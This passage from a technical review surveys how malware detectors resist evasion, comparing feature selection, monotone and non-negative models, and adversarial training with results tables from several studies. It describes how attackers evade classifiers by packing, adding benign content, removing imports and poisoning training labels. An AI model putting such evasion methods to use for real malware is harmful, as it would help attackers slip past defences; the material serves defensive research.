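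Leaving out negation doesn't have to make rules less accurate. When Švec and colleagues tuned their algorithms, turning off negation raised PARCEL's F1 score from 0.43 to 0.71 in one configuration and SPARCEL's from 0.54 to 0.77. This was probably because the software had fewer candidate rules to search in the same time, so the result doesn't show that absent features are uninformative. Turning off negation also didn't make the rules safe from evasion, since the software could still use "at most" conditions, the "few imports" mark and, with SPARCEL, exceptions.

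### Packing, removal and source code

A guarantee covers only the transformations in *M*. Packing is the most important omission, because it replaces much of what a static detector examines. Packing the Fareit file would probably hide its nine web addresses in compressed data and remove most of its 17 imports from the import table. It would also raise entropy and might add a writable, executable section. Some features would go down and others up, so neither file's feature vector would be below the other's and Proposition 1 would not apply. Incer and colleagues keep signs of packing as a feature, reasoning that an attacker who packs a program does so for a reason. But nothing ensures that these signs outweigh the evidence that packing hides.

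Microsoft says that to evade a monotone model, an attacker has to remove malicious features instead of adding clean ones. How hard they are to remove depends on the attacker. Gimenez and colleagues chose their 40 features to be difficult to change without the source code. The features include counts of sections and imported functions, and signs of tampering such as a removed signature or an altered DOS stub, the small program that follows the DOS header. But the malware's developer has the source code and can rewrite the program to avoid a suspicious import, then rebuild it. Gimenez and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds only as long as the designer keeps the list of attackers' capabilities up to date.

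Moving an import out of the import table and looking up the function at run time is a milder form of removal. Incer and colleagues consider this easy, so they merged import-table and run-time imports into one feature. They could do this because VirusTotal had also run the programs. A purely static detector would detect only that the import was missing. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their guarantee, although they acknowledge that both are feasible. Neither guarantee covers an attacker who tampers with the training data.

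The guarantee also limits which files a detector can tell apart, and using fewer features tightens this limit. If a benign file has at least as much of every feature as a malicious one, a monotone detector must give the benign file at least as high a score. For example, the Fareit file's five printed actions are all ordinary, so a harmless program with those actions, the same file and section features, and at least as many imports, web addresses and MZs would have to score at least as high as the malware. Herzog and colleagues appear to have counted how often this happens among Android apps. With a vocabulary of 10,000 features, 32% of the malicious apps had no feature that set them apart from some benign app. The figure fell to 14% with 100,000 features and to 3% with every string the extractor produced.

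## Attack experiments that vary the feature set

Proposition 1 guarantees robustness only for monotone classifiers, and most malware detectors are not monotone. To measure how much the choice of features helps an ordinary detector, researchers have to train the same kind of model on different feature sets and attack each version. Gimenez and colleagues ran the most direct such test.

### Forty hand-picked features against EMBER

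They compared EMBER's full feature set with their own 40 hard-to-change features. They trained six models on each set, using 12,000 benign files and 12,000 malicious files from 120 of the families that Dambra and colleagues had collected. The test set contained 55,000 malicious files from 550 other families and 4,611 benign files.

Gimenez and colleagues ran the attacks with secml-malware, an open-source toolkit that alters Windows programs while trying to keep them working. The attacks could query a detector but had no access to its internals. For each combination of model and feature set, the researchers took 200 malicious files that the detector had flagged and ran eight attacks on each file, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. A file counted as evading if any attack succeeded.

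| Model | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.946 | 98.5% | 0.962 | 81.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.923 | 99.0% | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| Neural network | 0.899 | 100% | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.837 | 93.5% | 0.886 | 0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 0.762 | 100% | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| Monotone neural network | 0.690 | 100% | 0.874 | 71.5% |

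The hand-picked features made every model more robust. Of the 200 files, 38 evaded the random forest with EMBER's features, but only three did with the 40 hand-picked ones. Gimenez and colleagues consider the forest with the hand-picked features the best compromise because its AUC fell by only 0.016. Nearest neighbours, which labels a file according to the most similar training files, improved the most, from 200 evasions with EMBER's features to 13 with the hand-picked ones. Hundreds of EMBER's columns describe a file's overall mix of bytes, so adding content can presumably move a malicious file close to benign ones.

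Some models lost more accuracy with the 40 hand-picked features than the random forest did. Boosted trees scored a random malicious file below a random benign one 2.5% of the time with EMBER's features and 7.7% of the time with the 40. The monotone models lost far more. None of the eight attacks got past them with the hand-picked features, as the theory predicts, but none got past the ordinary neural network either, and its AUC was more than 0.2 higher than the monotone network's.

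The reason the 40 features worked is less clear. They differ from EMBER's in number, content and how people selected them, and Gimenez and colleagues did not test 40 EMBER columns chosen only for predictive value. Because their set includes signs of tampering, a detector might also catch some attacked files by recognising the attack. The researchers chose features for resistance to change rather than readability, so the experiment does not test anything like the PE Malware Ontology.

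### Removing whatever the attacks lowered

Gimenez and colleagues also tested defences that start from the full EMBER set and need no malware expert. Each defence could learn from 1,033 attacked files and their originals.

The simplest defence compares each original file's feature vector with that of its attacked version and drops every feature whose value fell in any comparison. Adversarial training keeps all the features and adds the attacked files, labelled as malicious, to the training data. The third defence, ERDALT, learns new features from the old ones.

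| Defence | Model | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random forest | 0.962 | 81.0% |
| Hand-picked features | Random forest | 0.946 | 98.5% |
| Automatic removal | Random forest | 0.952 | 100% |
| Automatic removal | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.938 | 100% |
| Automatic removal | Monotone boosted trees | 0.867 | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Random forest | 0.976 | About 95% |
| Adversarial training | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.976 | About 95% |
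| ERDALT | Neural network | 0.930 | 96.0% |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 0.855 | 100% |

Automatic removal did at least as well as the experts on both measures. Its lead in robustness is only three files out of 200, which could easily be chance, and a detector that stops all 200 attacks might still let through up to about 1.5% of attacked files in the long run. Still, these figures give no evidence that expert judgement was needed. Adversarial training was a few points less robust but had the best AUC, slightly above the undefended models. A developer who can produce attacked files to train on may therefore not have to remove any features.

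The experts were suspicious of byte histograms, and the automatic method removed every column of both the byte histogram and the byte-entropy histogram, along with about 98% of the string columns. It kept all 128 export columns and, judging by the shares that Gimenez and colleagues report, about three-quarters of the header columns. By the same calculation, roughly 900 columns remained, well over half of them hashed import names, so an analyst still couldn't read the detector even though it was robust.

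This method can only remove a feature that some attack in the sample lowered. If none of the attacks rewrote the linker version, the method would keep that field, however easy it is to rewrite. The quality of the automatic choice is therefore limited by the attacks in the sample, whereas an expert can rule out a feature because of an attack nobody has carried out yet.

### How ERDALT builds new features

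Dropping a feature wastes information if an attacker can lower its value only by raising another feature's value. For example, an attacker can replace calls to one Windows function with calls to an interchangeable one, but the sum of the two counts stays the same. ERDALT (Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation) is designed to find such combinations automatically.

Its input is a list of feature changes. For an edit *T* and a program *P*, the change is

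δ = φ(*T*(*P*)) − φ(*P*).

The first layer of the network only multiplies the feature vector by a matrix *W*, which gives a vector of new features. Training penalises *W* whenever *W*δ has a negative entry for a known edit δ, so the known edits tend not to lower the new features. Another penalty pushes *W* towards a diagonal matrix, in which each new feature depends on a single old one. The later layers are monotone, and the usual classification loss trains the whole network to separate malicious from benign files.

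Suppose the first layer meets its condition exactly and the attacker makes *n* edits in a row, turning *P* into *P′*. The changes add up, so

*W*φ(*P′*) = *W*φ(*P*) + *W*δ₁ + … + *W*δₙ.

The added terms have no negative entries, so none of the new features decreases, and the monotone layers cannot lower the score however many edits are made.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible changes and that training includes all of them. This works for counts, since adding one import changes a count by one in any file, but not for shares. A million added non-zero bytes would lower the Fareit file's share of zero bytes from 4.3% to 3.0%, but the share in a file ten times as large, with the same mix of bytes, would fall only to 4.1%. Because the change depends on the file's size, training cannot include every possible change. ERDALT with EMBER's features is therefore robust only to the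 extent that it generalises from its training examples, and 4% of the test files evaded it.

Gimenez and colleagues removed parts of ERDALT to see what each contributed:

| Linear first layer | Monotone upper layers | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| Yes | No | 0.943 | 91.0% |
| No | Yes | 0.874 | 71.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.930 | 96.0% |

Making the network monotone lowered robustness by 10.5 points when the network used EMBER's features directly, but raised it by 5 points when the linear layer processed them first. A monotone classifier apparently helps only when attackers mostly can't lower the values of its inputs. The linear layer by itself improved both measures, which Gimenez and colleagues attribute to its ability to ignore fragile features.

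ERDALT gave weight to about 85% of the histogram columns, all of which automatic removal had dropped, and to nearly all the string columns. It dropped about half of the export columns, probably because they are of little use in telling whether a file is malicious. Gimenez and colleagues call the method more explainable than adversarial training. That may be true of features based on a single column, but an analyst would learn little from a weighted sum of byte shares.

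### What one toolkit can show

All eight attacks came from one package, and the defences trained on attacked files seem to have used the same package. The results therefore show how well the defences resist familiar kinds of attack. An attacker with a different set of edits, or with the source code, might do much better.

The time limit also makes slow detectors look more robust, because an attack that waits longer for each answer gets fewer attempts. Most malware authors can spend more than a minute on a file. Gimenez and colleagues do not report how many attempts the attack made against each detector.

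A more basic problem is that they report accuracy only as AUC, which doesn't depend on the detection threshold, while robustness does. Lowering the threshold makes any detector harder to evade but causes more false alarms. Two detectors with robustness of 81% and 98.5% may differ partly because one flags more benign files. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) points out that a detector's false-positive rate affects how easy it is to evade, so a fair comparison has to hold that rate fixed. The gap for nearest neighbours is probably too large to be explained this way, but the smaller gaps in the tables could change if the rate were fixed.

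### Smaller sets that made evasion easier

An older study of Android malware reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reducing features. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks on 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps, using 545,333 yes-or-no features. Their attack could switch on at most 20 features per app. It could only add entries to the manifest, the file where an Android app declares its permissions and components, because extra entries there do not disturb the program. The attack succeeded on about 62% of the malware that the network had detected.

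They hoped that a smaller feature set would leave the attacker fewer options. Usually it made the attack easier:

| Features kept | Result of the attack |
|---|---|
| All 545,333 | About 62% of detected malware evaded |
| Only the 233,727 manifest features | Up to 99% evaded |
| 177,438 features, after the mildest filter for rare ones | About 8 points fewer evaded in one configuration |
| Up to 1,600 features with the most information about the label | At least 70% evaded |
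| About 1,700 features with the most information | About 60% evaded |
| Features with the least information | 82% evaded on average |

Grosse and colleagues explain that each feature in a small set has more influence on the verdict, so an attacker needs fewer changes. The attack made an average of 12.5 changes with up to 1,600 informative features, compared with about 15 with the full set.

The 99% result is weaker evidence against selection than it appears. Restricting the network to manifest features removed everything in the app's code, which this attacker couldn't change, and kept only features that the attacker could add. An expert choosing features for robustness would not do that. The rows about informative features give more cause for concern, because many developers choose features by how well they predict. A set chosen that way can be smaller but easier to evade, so methods such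 as CAFE-GB, which select EMBER features by their importance to a model, call for caution.

Grosse and colleagues also tried adversarial training. Adding 100 attacked samples to one network's training data lowered the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%, but adding 250 raised it to as much as 79%. They retrained only once, for a single pass, and suggest that repeated rounds might work better.

*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, by Zhang, Chan and colleagues, describes a feature-selection method, first published in 2015, that takes evasion into account. For each candidate feature set, it estimates the classifier's accuracy and the smallest change that would flip a sample's verdict, averaged over the samples, then looks for a set that does well on both. According to the summary in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far,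 2026), the method was more robust than selection for accuracy alone, both on spam and on malicious PDF files. However, it measures security by how much an attacker has to change, and malware authors can easily make large changes. The measure suits spam better, because inserting too many harmless words or misspelling too many suspicious ones can ruin the message.

### Features that malware cannot do without

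Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, looked for "conserved" features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious behaviour. In a PDF file that uses JavaScript to attack, for example, the path to the script is conserved, but the presence of an author's name is not. A missing author may still be an excellent statistical sign of malware, because attackers don't bother to fill in the field.

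Tong and colleagues' main attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF file and uses a sandbox to check that the file still does harm. They ran it on 100 malicious files against four detectors: SL2013, its successor Hidost, and two versions of PDFRate. SL2013 and Hidost record which structural paths occur in a file. PDFRate uses metadata and counts of keywords, with the original numbers in one version and each number reduced to "zero" or "not zero" in the other.

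| Detector | Features | No defence | Trained on EvadeML's files | Trained on altered vectors | The same, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 961 | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numbers | 135 | 2% | 96% | 100% | Not applicable |
| PDFRate, yes or no | 135 | 100% | Not needed | 100% | 100% |

Each entry shows what percentage of the 100 files failed to evade detection. Hidost merges paths with similar meanings, partly to make evasion harder, which leaves it with about a sixth of SL2013's features. An expert might do something similar by hand, yet Hidost was even easier to evade than SL2013. PDFRate went from 2% to 100% with the same 135 features when it recorded whether each was present instead of how much of it there was. So how a feature is encoded can matter more than whether it is kept. An attacker can easily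 change how often a keyword occurs, but may be unable to remove the last occurrence.

Tong and colleagues then retrained SL2013 with only its eight conserved features, which are tied to malicious function, and EvadeML never evaded the retrained detector. When they used a statistical method to choose eight features instead, only three of those were conserved, and the detector was easy to evade. The experiment with 40 Windows features lacked this comparison between feature sets of the same size.

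The eight features were not enough for a usable detector, though. At a threshold where 4% of benign files raised an alarm, the detector missed 11% of the malware. A detector that checked only whether the file contained JavaScript missed 14% at the same false-positive rate and also resisted EvadeML. Other attacks then got past conserved features. Malware may need these features to do harm, but a detector can use them only if its extractor finds them. One attack placed malicious scripts in harmless files under paths that the detectors did not record. Another exploited a flaw in how PDFRate's extractor reads names, and a detector using only conserved features had zero robustness against it.

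Tong and colleagues got their best results by keeping all the features and using the conserved ones to make training more realistic. They repeatedly altered the feature vectors of malicious files, added the vectors that evaded detection to the training data and retrained. For the results in the last column of the table, the simulated attacker could not change the conserved features. This kept impossible attacks out of training, and the AUC stayed at about 0.998 or higher. PDFRate trained this way kept 98% robustness even against the attack that exploited the extractor's flaw.

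They also compared an algorithm's list of conserved features with the list an expert would naturally give, which they took to be the features involving JavaScript. The expert list gave 100% robustness for SL2013, compared with 87% for the algorithm's list, but it missed something important for Hidost, where it gave 53% compared with 100%.

Detectors trained on EvadeML's own files had almost perfect robustness in the table, but this did not carry over to other attacks. Against MalGAN, which only adds features, most of those detectors had 0% robustness, while the ones trained with conserved features stayed at 100%. This makes the roughly 95% that Gimenez and colleagues report for adversarial training harder to interpret, because they tested with only one toolkit.

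### Attacks that alter data and not files

Meymani and Razavi-Far's own experiments compared standard methods of feature reduction. They trained five classifiers on more than 11,000 malware samples with over 260 features. The task was to sort the samples into 16 classes linked to state-backed and other organised hacking groups, not to tell malware from harmless software. They tried four ways of reducing the features:

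- principal component analysis, which replaces the features with a smaller number of combinations that vary the most
- permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and keeps those whose shuffling hurts the model most
- recursive elimination, which repeatedly drops the least important feature and retrains
- mutual information, which ranks each feature by how much it reveals about the class

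Two of the attacks tampered with the training data, one by changing labels and the other by planting a hidden trigger. The third added the same number to every feature of every test sample. Permutation importance and mutual information reduced the damage in most cases, but the other two methods often increased it. The results also depended on the classifier. All four methods improved a support vector machine's accuracy, but none consistently helped a random forest, and principal component analysis made nearest neighbours perform much worse under the attack on test samples.

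Meymani and Razavi-Far conclude that no method works everywhere, which fits the other studies. But their results have little bearing on evasion, which they leave to future work. No edit to a program raises all its features by the same amount, and nobody checked whether a working file could have the altered values.

Their main measure can also be misleading. It is the performance lost under attack before feature reduction minus the performance lost under attack afterward. Suppose an attack lowers a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 60% before feature reduction and from 50% to 40% afterward. The measure would show an improvement of 20 points, even though the reduced classifier is less accurate both with and without the attack.

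### Recent attacks on EMBER's features

Attackers have become very good at evading detectors that use the full EMBER set. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, from May 2026, ran five attack programs in six configurations against two collections of malware and kept the best result for each file. In one collection, 98.4% of the 18,750 files that EMBER's 2018 classifier had detected evaded it after being altered. In the other, 92.2% of 25,204 did. The researchers note that attack programs sometimes break files, and they did not check whether the altered files still worked, so the rates for working malware are probably somewhat lower.

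Those rates are far above the evasion rates of 18% to 28.5% for most of Gimenez and colleagues' undefended EMBER models. More attack programs and more time probably explain much of the difference, although the classifiers and files also differ. An evasion rate from a one-minute test is best read as a minimum.

The classifier released with EMBER2024 was harder to evade than the older one. It detected 97.6% of the original files in the first collection, compared with 42.1% for the older classifier, and the attack programs had relatively little success against it. EMBER2024's feature set is larger and includes more header fields of the kind that Švec and colleagues dropped. Its classifier was also trained on more and newer files, so the extra features may not explain the improvement. Still, adding low-level features did not make this detector easier to evade.

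A smaller study shows more clearly what the attacks change. In *A Unified Comparison of Tabular and Graph-Based Feature Representations in Machine Learning*, Bettaieb, Lucca and colleagues (2025) trained boosted trees on EMBER's features and attacked them with MAB-Malware, a program that learns which edits work. The attack succeeded on 99.1% of the detected files. MAB-Malware can add harmless content, add or rename sections, swap instructions for equivalent ones, and remove signatures, checksums and debugging information. These edits do not include changing the linker version or the timestamp, so dropping those two fields would not have protected the model against the edits this attack used, even though both fields are trivial to rewrite. Of the five programs in the 2026 study, only MalwareTotal is described as altering the linker version, and it makes many other changes at the same time.

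Bettaieb and colleagues also packed their test files with UPX, a common compression tool. Packing changed all but three of the features the model used, but the model still detected 96.3% of the packed malware. It also flagged about 7% of the packed benign files, which suggests that it treated packing itself as somewhat suspicious. The number of features an attacker changes is a poor predictor of whether the attack will work, since many of the changes may raise the malware score.

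*On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* tested a selection nearly the opposite of the one in the PE Malware Ontology. The researchers kept EMBER's two histograms, strings and section features, and dropped the rest, including headers and imports, because earlier work had found that neural networks rely too heavily on headers. Moving pieces of a program's code to new places lowered a random forest's detection rate from 60% to 46% on the 1,148 malicious files that the attack software could process. Detection was already poor before the attack, and the researchers didn't test a version with the full feature set, so we can't tell whether dropping the headers helped. Files altered to evade a different detector, MalConv, lowered the same forest's detection rate only from 77% to 74%, which suggests that evasion is much harder for an attacker who can't query the target detector.

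### Keeping fragile features and training against their changes

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* that the winning attacks from a public evasion competition changed only three groups of EMBER features, the byte histogram, the byte-entropy histogram and the section features. This list looks slightly incomplete, because adding bytes normally raises the file size too. The result supports the experts' distrust of byte histograms, but the attacks also changed features of the sections, which are central to the PE Malware Ontology and to many of the rules learned from it.

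They did not drop the three groups. They trained a neural network against simulated changes δ, with the limit

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε,

where the matrix Ω sets how far each feature may move. Standard adversarial training treats all features alike. Erdemir and colleagues instead let some features move further than others, for example according to how features vary together in benign files. In the version that stood for expert knowledge, only the three groups that real attacks had changed could move at all. Every uneven version resisted the competition's attacks better than standard adversarial training did. The version based on benign files came close to the expert one at most settings, without anyone having to say which features attackers change.

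In tests on PDF files, an undefended network stopped 11.1% of EvadeML attacks. Standard adversarial training raised this to 87.4%, and the version based on benign files raised it to 92.9%. Both methods lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99.5% to just under 98%.

The effect of adversarial training depends heavily on how the added files are labelled. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, adding correctly labelled attacked files to the training set generally lowered the share of attacked files that evaded a new classifier. But when the researchers labelled the added files as benign, as might happen if another detector supplied the labels, files making up 0.5% of the training data raised that share from 26.1% to 92.8%. The classifier's results on ordinary files hardly changed, so its developer might not notice the problem.

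Bettaieb and colleagues found a different failure after retraining their model on attacked files. The retrained model caught 99.9% of the attacked test files that had evaded the original model, but only 10.6% of attacked malware from another source, collected in late 2024. On unaltered files from new sources, retraining lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 53.2%, which is barely better than guessing on a balanced set. The 99.9% figure is also generous, because the attacked files were made to evade the original model and the researchers did not rerun the attack on the retrained one.

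## Experiments with detectors that cannot be swayed by added content

Making a detector monotone protects it even against additions its developer has never seen, unlike retraining it on attacked files. However, a monotone detector has to ignore most signs that a file is harmless, and several groups have measured how much malware it misses as a result.

### The thirteen-point loss

Incer and colleagues started with about 200,000 yes-or-no features from VirusTotal reports. Dropping the categories that an attacker can easily change in both directions left about 100,000. They also recoded some of the remaining features so that easy edits could only switch them on:

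- Counts of file operations became thresholds, such as "opened at least 32 files".
- One feature for the use of any packer replaced a separate feature for each packer, because an attacker can switch packers.
- Signature features covered only well-known publishers that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones. Each feature is on when that publisher's signature is missing.

The experiments used boosted trees trained with XGBoost, which has a built-in option for monotone models. When a tree splits on a feature, the software limits the scores in the branches below so that switching the feature on can never lower a file's score.

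The data covered 1.1 million programs and 5.7 million scans from 2011 to 2014. A program counted as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it. For each of five dates, Incer and colleagues trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. An ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% of the malware on average, at a false-positive rate of 0.9%. The monotone classifier with the reduced set detected 61.9%, at a false-positive rate of 1.0%. The difference, which later papers cite as a loss of 13%, is 13 percentage points, or about 17% of the malware that the ordinary classifier caught. It ranged from 8 to 20 points depending on the date.

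This comparison changed the features and the classifier together. Incer and colleagues did not test an ordinary classifier on the reduced set, so it is unclear how much of the 13-point loss came from the experts' selection and how much from the constraint. They also ran no attacks, so the protection depends on their judgement of which features are hard to change. Some of those judgements are doubtful. They dropped mutex names because a malware author can rename a mutex, but they kept file paths. One of the most useful features in the monotone classifier was opening a file called SAItest.txt. If the malware creates that file itself, its author could presumably rename it as easily as a mutex.

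Incer and colleagues also tried flagging a file if either the ordinary or the monotone classifier flagged it, with stricter thresholds to keep false positives near 1%. Averaged over the five dates, this combination detected 75.2% of the malware, about the same as the ordinary classifier. The monotone classifier in the combination detected 56.0% on its own, and none of the easy edits can hide those files. A developer could therefore make detection of more than half of the malware resistant to these edits with almost no loss in ordinary detection. Making the whole detector monotone raises that resistant share by another six percentage points but lowers ordinary detection by 13 points.

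### Execution logs and raw bytes

A monotone score is also useful for monitoring a running program. In *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection* (2018), Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues built a network whose score never falls as a program's log grows. They replaced the weights with their absolute values and summarised patterns in the log by their maximum rather than their average, which a new entry can lower.

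On complete logs, the unconstrained model had an AUC of 0.999998, while the monotone models had AUCs between 0.987 and 0.994, depending on their type. The best monotone model put about 6,200 in every million pairs of malicious and benign programs in the wrong order, compared with two for the unconstrained model. But in a real-time test that used each program's highest score at any point in its run, the unconstrained model's AUC was only 0.51. Its score often rose and fell during a run, so harmless programs could temporarily look malicious. That test used only 1,000 logs, and the unconstrained model was designed for complete logs.

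The monotone score also helps an analyst interpret a detection, because it jumps at the log lines that the model scores as suspicious. In one ransomware log, the score rose as the program modified and renamed file after file, and it crossed the threshold after about 350 events. Stopping the program then would have saved the remaining files.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, used a simpler constraint. After each training step, they set every negative weight to zero, so that no input could count as evidence that a file is harmless. They applied this to MalConv and to a linear model that records which six-byte sequences occur in a file, training both on two million files. Their attacker knew everything about the model and added an unused section filled with benign-looking bytes.

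| Model | Accuracy | Malware detected | Detected files that evaded after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 89.4% | 88.8% | 0.6% |
| Six-byte sequences | 95.5% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Six-byte sequences, non-negative | 91.1% | 88.5% | 0% |

Nearly all the lost accuracy came from missed malware. The linear model could resist this attack without expert-chosen features, because added bytes can only switch its inputs on.

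Fleshman and colleagues traced the 0.6%, which should have been zero, to the special symbol that pads short files to a fixed length. Malicious files in the training set were smaller on average, so the network had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Adding a section to a file left less padding, so even random bytes could help it evade detection. This version of MalConv therefore used file length, although file size was not one of its input features. Suciu and colleagues had found no sign that their versions did so.

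Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2021), in *Mal2GCN*, found a more basic flaw in the non-negative MalConv, which is that the network is not monotone. MalConv first replaces each byte with a learned vector. Byte values are labels here, so replacing one byte with another can lower the numbers that reach the next layer, even if all the weights are non-negative. The researchers added harmless-looking code that never runs to the source of one malicious tool and compiled 2,000 versions, 99.92% of which evaded the non-negative MalConv.

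Their own detector takes in a graph of which functions in a program call which others, and counts each function's uses of 500 Windows functions and 500 strings. Making the weights non-negative lowered its accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%, whereas MalConv lost 4.5 points on the same files. The constrained detector caught all 2,000 versions, although they all came from the same tool.

The guarantee covers calls and strings added inside existing functions, but not whole new functions, because the detector averages over all the functions in a program. A new function with few suspicious calls can lower that average, just as padding lowers a section's entropy.

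### PDF detectors when deletions are allowed

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, compared monotone trees with neural networks trained to resist particular edits. A PDF file has a tree structure, and they considered edits to the branches directly under the root. For each malicious test file, they tried to prove that no permitted edit could make the detector classify it as benign. The table gives the share of these files for which they succeeded.

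| Detector | False positives | Insertions in one branch | Unlimited insertions | Deletions in one branch | Deletions in two branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 90.3% | 49.8% |
| Monotone trees | 1.78% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 7.7% | 0% |
| Network trained on edits to one branch | 0.56% | 91.9% | 0% | 99.7% | 85.3% |
| The same, also trained on unlimited insertions | 1.89% | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% |

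Only monotone models reached about 99% for every kind of insertion. They raised 48 false alarms on the 2,698 benign test files, compared with two for the ordinary network. They also had almost no protection against deletions.

The deletion figures understate the robustness of these detectors, because deleting a branch can remove the exploit and leave a harmless file. Chen and colleagues therefore also ran an attack that moved the exploit to another part of the document, deleted other content, and used a sandbox to check that the file was still harmful. Every tested file evaded the monotone trees with changes to at most ten features. The network in the last row still caught 44% after three weeks of attacks.

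### Why a maximum keeps what a sum can lose

In November 2026, Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce the cost of monotonicity with MalSets, a detector for Android apps. It uses an extractor called Drebin, which turns an app into a set of strings naming its permissions, the functions it calls and so on. A typical neural network for this task uses a fixed list of strings. Its first layer holds a learned vector *w*ₛ for each string *s* and adds up the vectors of the strings that an app contains:

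*r* = Σ *w*ₛ.

Each entry of *r* is called a channel. Suppose there are just three strings and two channels, one that mostly responds to malware and one that mostly responds to harmless apps:

| String | Malware channel | Benign channel |
|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages to paid numbers | 3 | 0 |
| Has a game settings page | −2 | 2 |
| Uses a common advertising library | −2 | 1 |

The malicious app contains only the first string, and the attacker adds the other two. The detector flags any app that scores at least 2. The last two columns compare a score that subtracts the benign channel with one that ignores it.

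| | Malware channel | Benign channel | Malware minus benign | Malware channel only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original app | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| After additions, using sums | −1 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| After additions, using maximums | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the detector uses sums, the added strings cancel the evidence of malware, and the app escapes detection under either final score. If it uses maximums, the malware channel stays at 3, because added content cannot lower the largest value. The app still escapes if the final score subtracts the benign channel, which the added strings raised from 0 to 2. The detector needs both maximums and a final score with no negative weights to stop the attack.

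MalSets combines the two. A general-purpose text model from OpenAI converts each string into 3,072 numbers, and a small network reduces these to 200 channels. The detector takes the maximum of each channel over all the strings and adds up the results with non-negative weights. If an app has the set of strings *S* and an attacker adds the set *o*, then

*r*(*S* ∪ *o*) = max(*r*(*S*), *r*(*o*)) ≥ *r*(*S*),

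so the score cannot fall.

The small network can still have negative weights because it processes each string separately, so an added string can't change the result for another. Earlier non-negative networks did not allow negative weights in any layer. Each channel's value also comes from a single string, which an analyst could look up, though Herzog and colleagues did not test MalSets as a source of explanations.

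The text model lets MalSets use strings that first appear after training, and 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occurred in the training year. The detectors in the comparison used a fixed list of 10,000 strings, which covered about a quarter of the strings in a typical app.

### Thirty months of Android apps

The data consisted of 224,965 Google Play apps uploaded between 2021 and 2024. About a tenth counted as malicious because at least two antivirus products had flagged them. Herzog and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2021, tuned them on apps from the first half of 2022 and tested them on apps from the following 30 months. Each month, they gave every detector correct labels for 400 new apps, usually those it had classified with the least confidence, and trained it on them.

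The attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from a collection of 33,280 taken from benign apps. There were five attacks:

- random pieces, with no knowledge of the detector
- random pieces that add at least one feature the detector uses
- EvadeDroid, which tries random pieces and keeps those that lower the score
- AdvDroidZero, which uses the detector's scores to guide its search
- the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which knows the whole model and picks the piece that lowers the score most

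Even the first of the five attacks got an average of 62% of detected malware past the non-monotone detectors. The last got 96% past them, but none of the five succeeded against MalSets.

The proof already implied that result for any attack that only adds strings, so the zeros mainly confirm that the software works as designed. Herzog and colleagues also applied the previously recorded effect of each piece of code to the features, rather than building and running the altered apps. The F1 scores, which show how well each detector works with and without an attacker, are more informative. The middle column gives the scores under the strongest attack, with the altered apps kept out of later training. In the last column, altered apps replaced the originals, so a detector could learn from any that were among its 400 labelled apps.

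| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, strongest attack | F1, attacked apps available for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD, a reinforcement-learning detector | 0.436 | 0.000 | 0.323 |
| LightGBM | 0.381 | 0.000 | 0.091 |
| DeepDrebin, the network design of Grosse and colleagues | 0.375 | 0.000 | 0.174 |
| MalSets without the monotone constraint | 0.481 | 0.023 | 0.367 |
| LightGBM, monotone | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.239 |
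| DeepDrebin, non-negative | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 |

All these scores are low, partly because malware is rare in the data and changes over time. Flagging every app as malware would give an F1 score of about 0.17, which is higher than the non-negative DeepDrebin's score.

The unconstrained version of MalSets performed almost as well as the monotone one once it could learn from attacked apps, although about a quarter of the malware it would otherwise have detected still evaded it. Its F1 score fell to 0.303 when the attacker kept adding code to an app until the detector was confidently wrong about it, which made the app unlikely to be chosen for labelling.

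### How much accuracy the guarantee costs

Herzog and colleagues changed one part of the detector at a time, which separates the effects that Incer and colleagues mixed in their comparison. The evasion rates are for the strongest attack.

| Version | F1, no attack | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 0.375 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin, only the last layer non-negative | 0.175 | 100% |
| Separate processing of each string, with sums | 0.409 | 99.9% |
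| The same, with maximums | 0.457 | 99.5% |
| Text model added, same 10,000 strings | 0.429 | 97.1% |
| All strings | 0.481 | 96.5% |
| All strings, monotone final layer (MalSets) | 0.384 | 0% |
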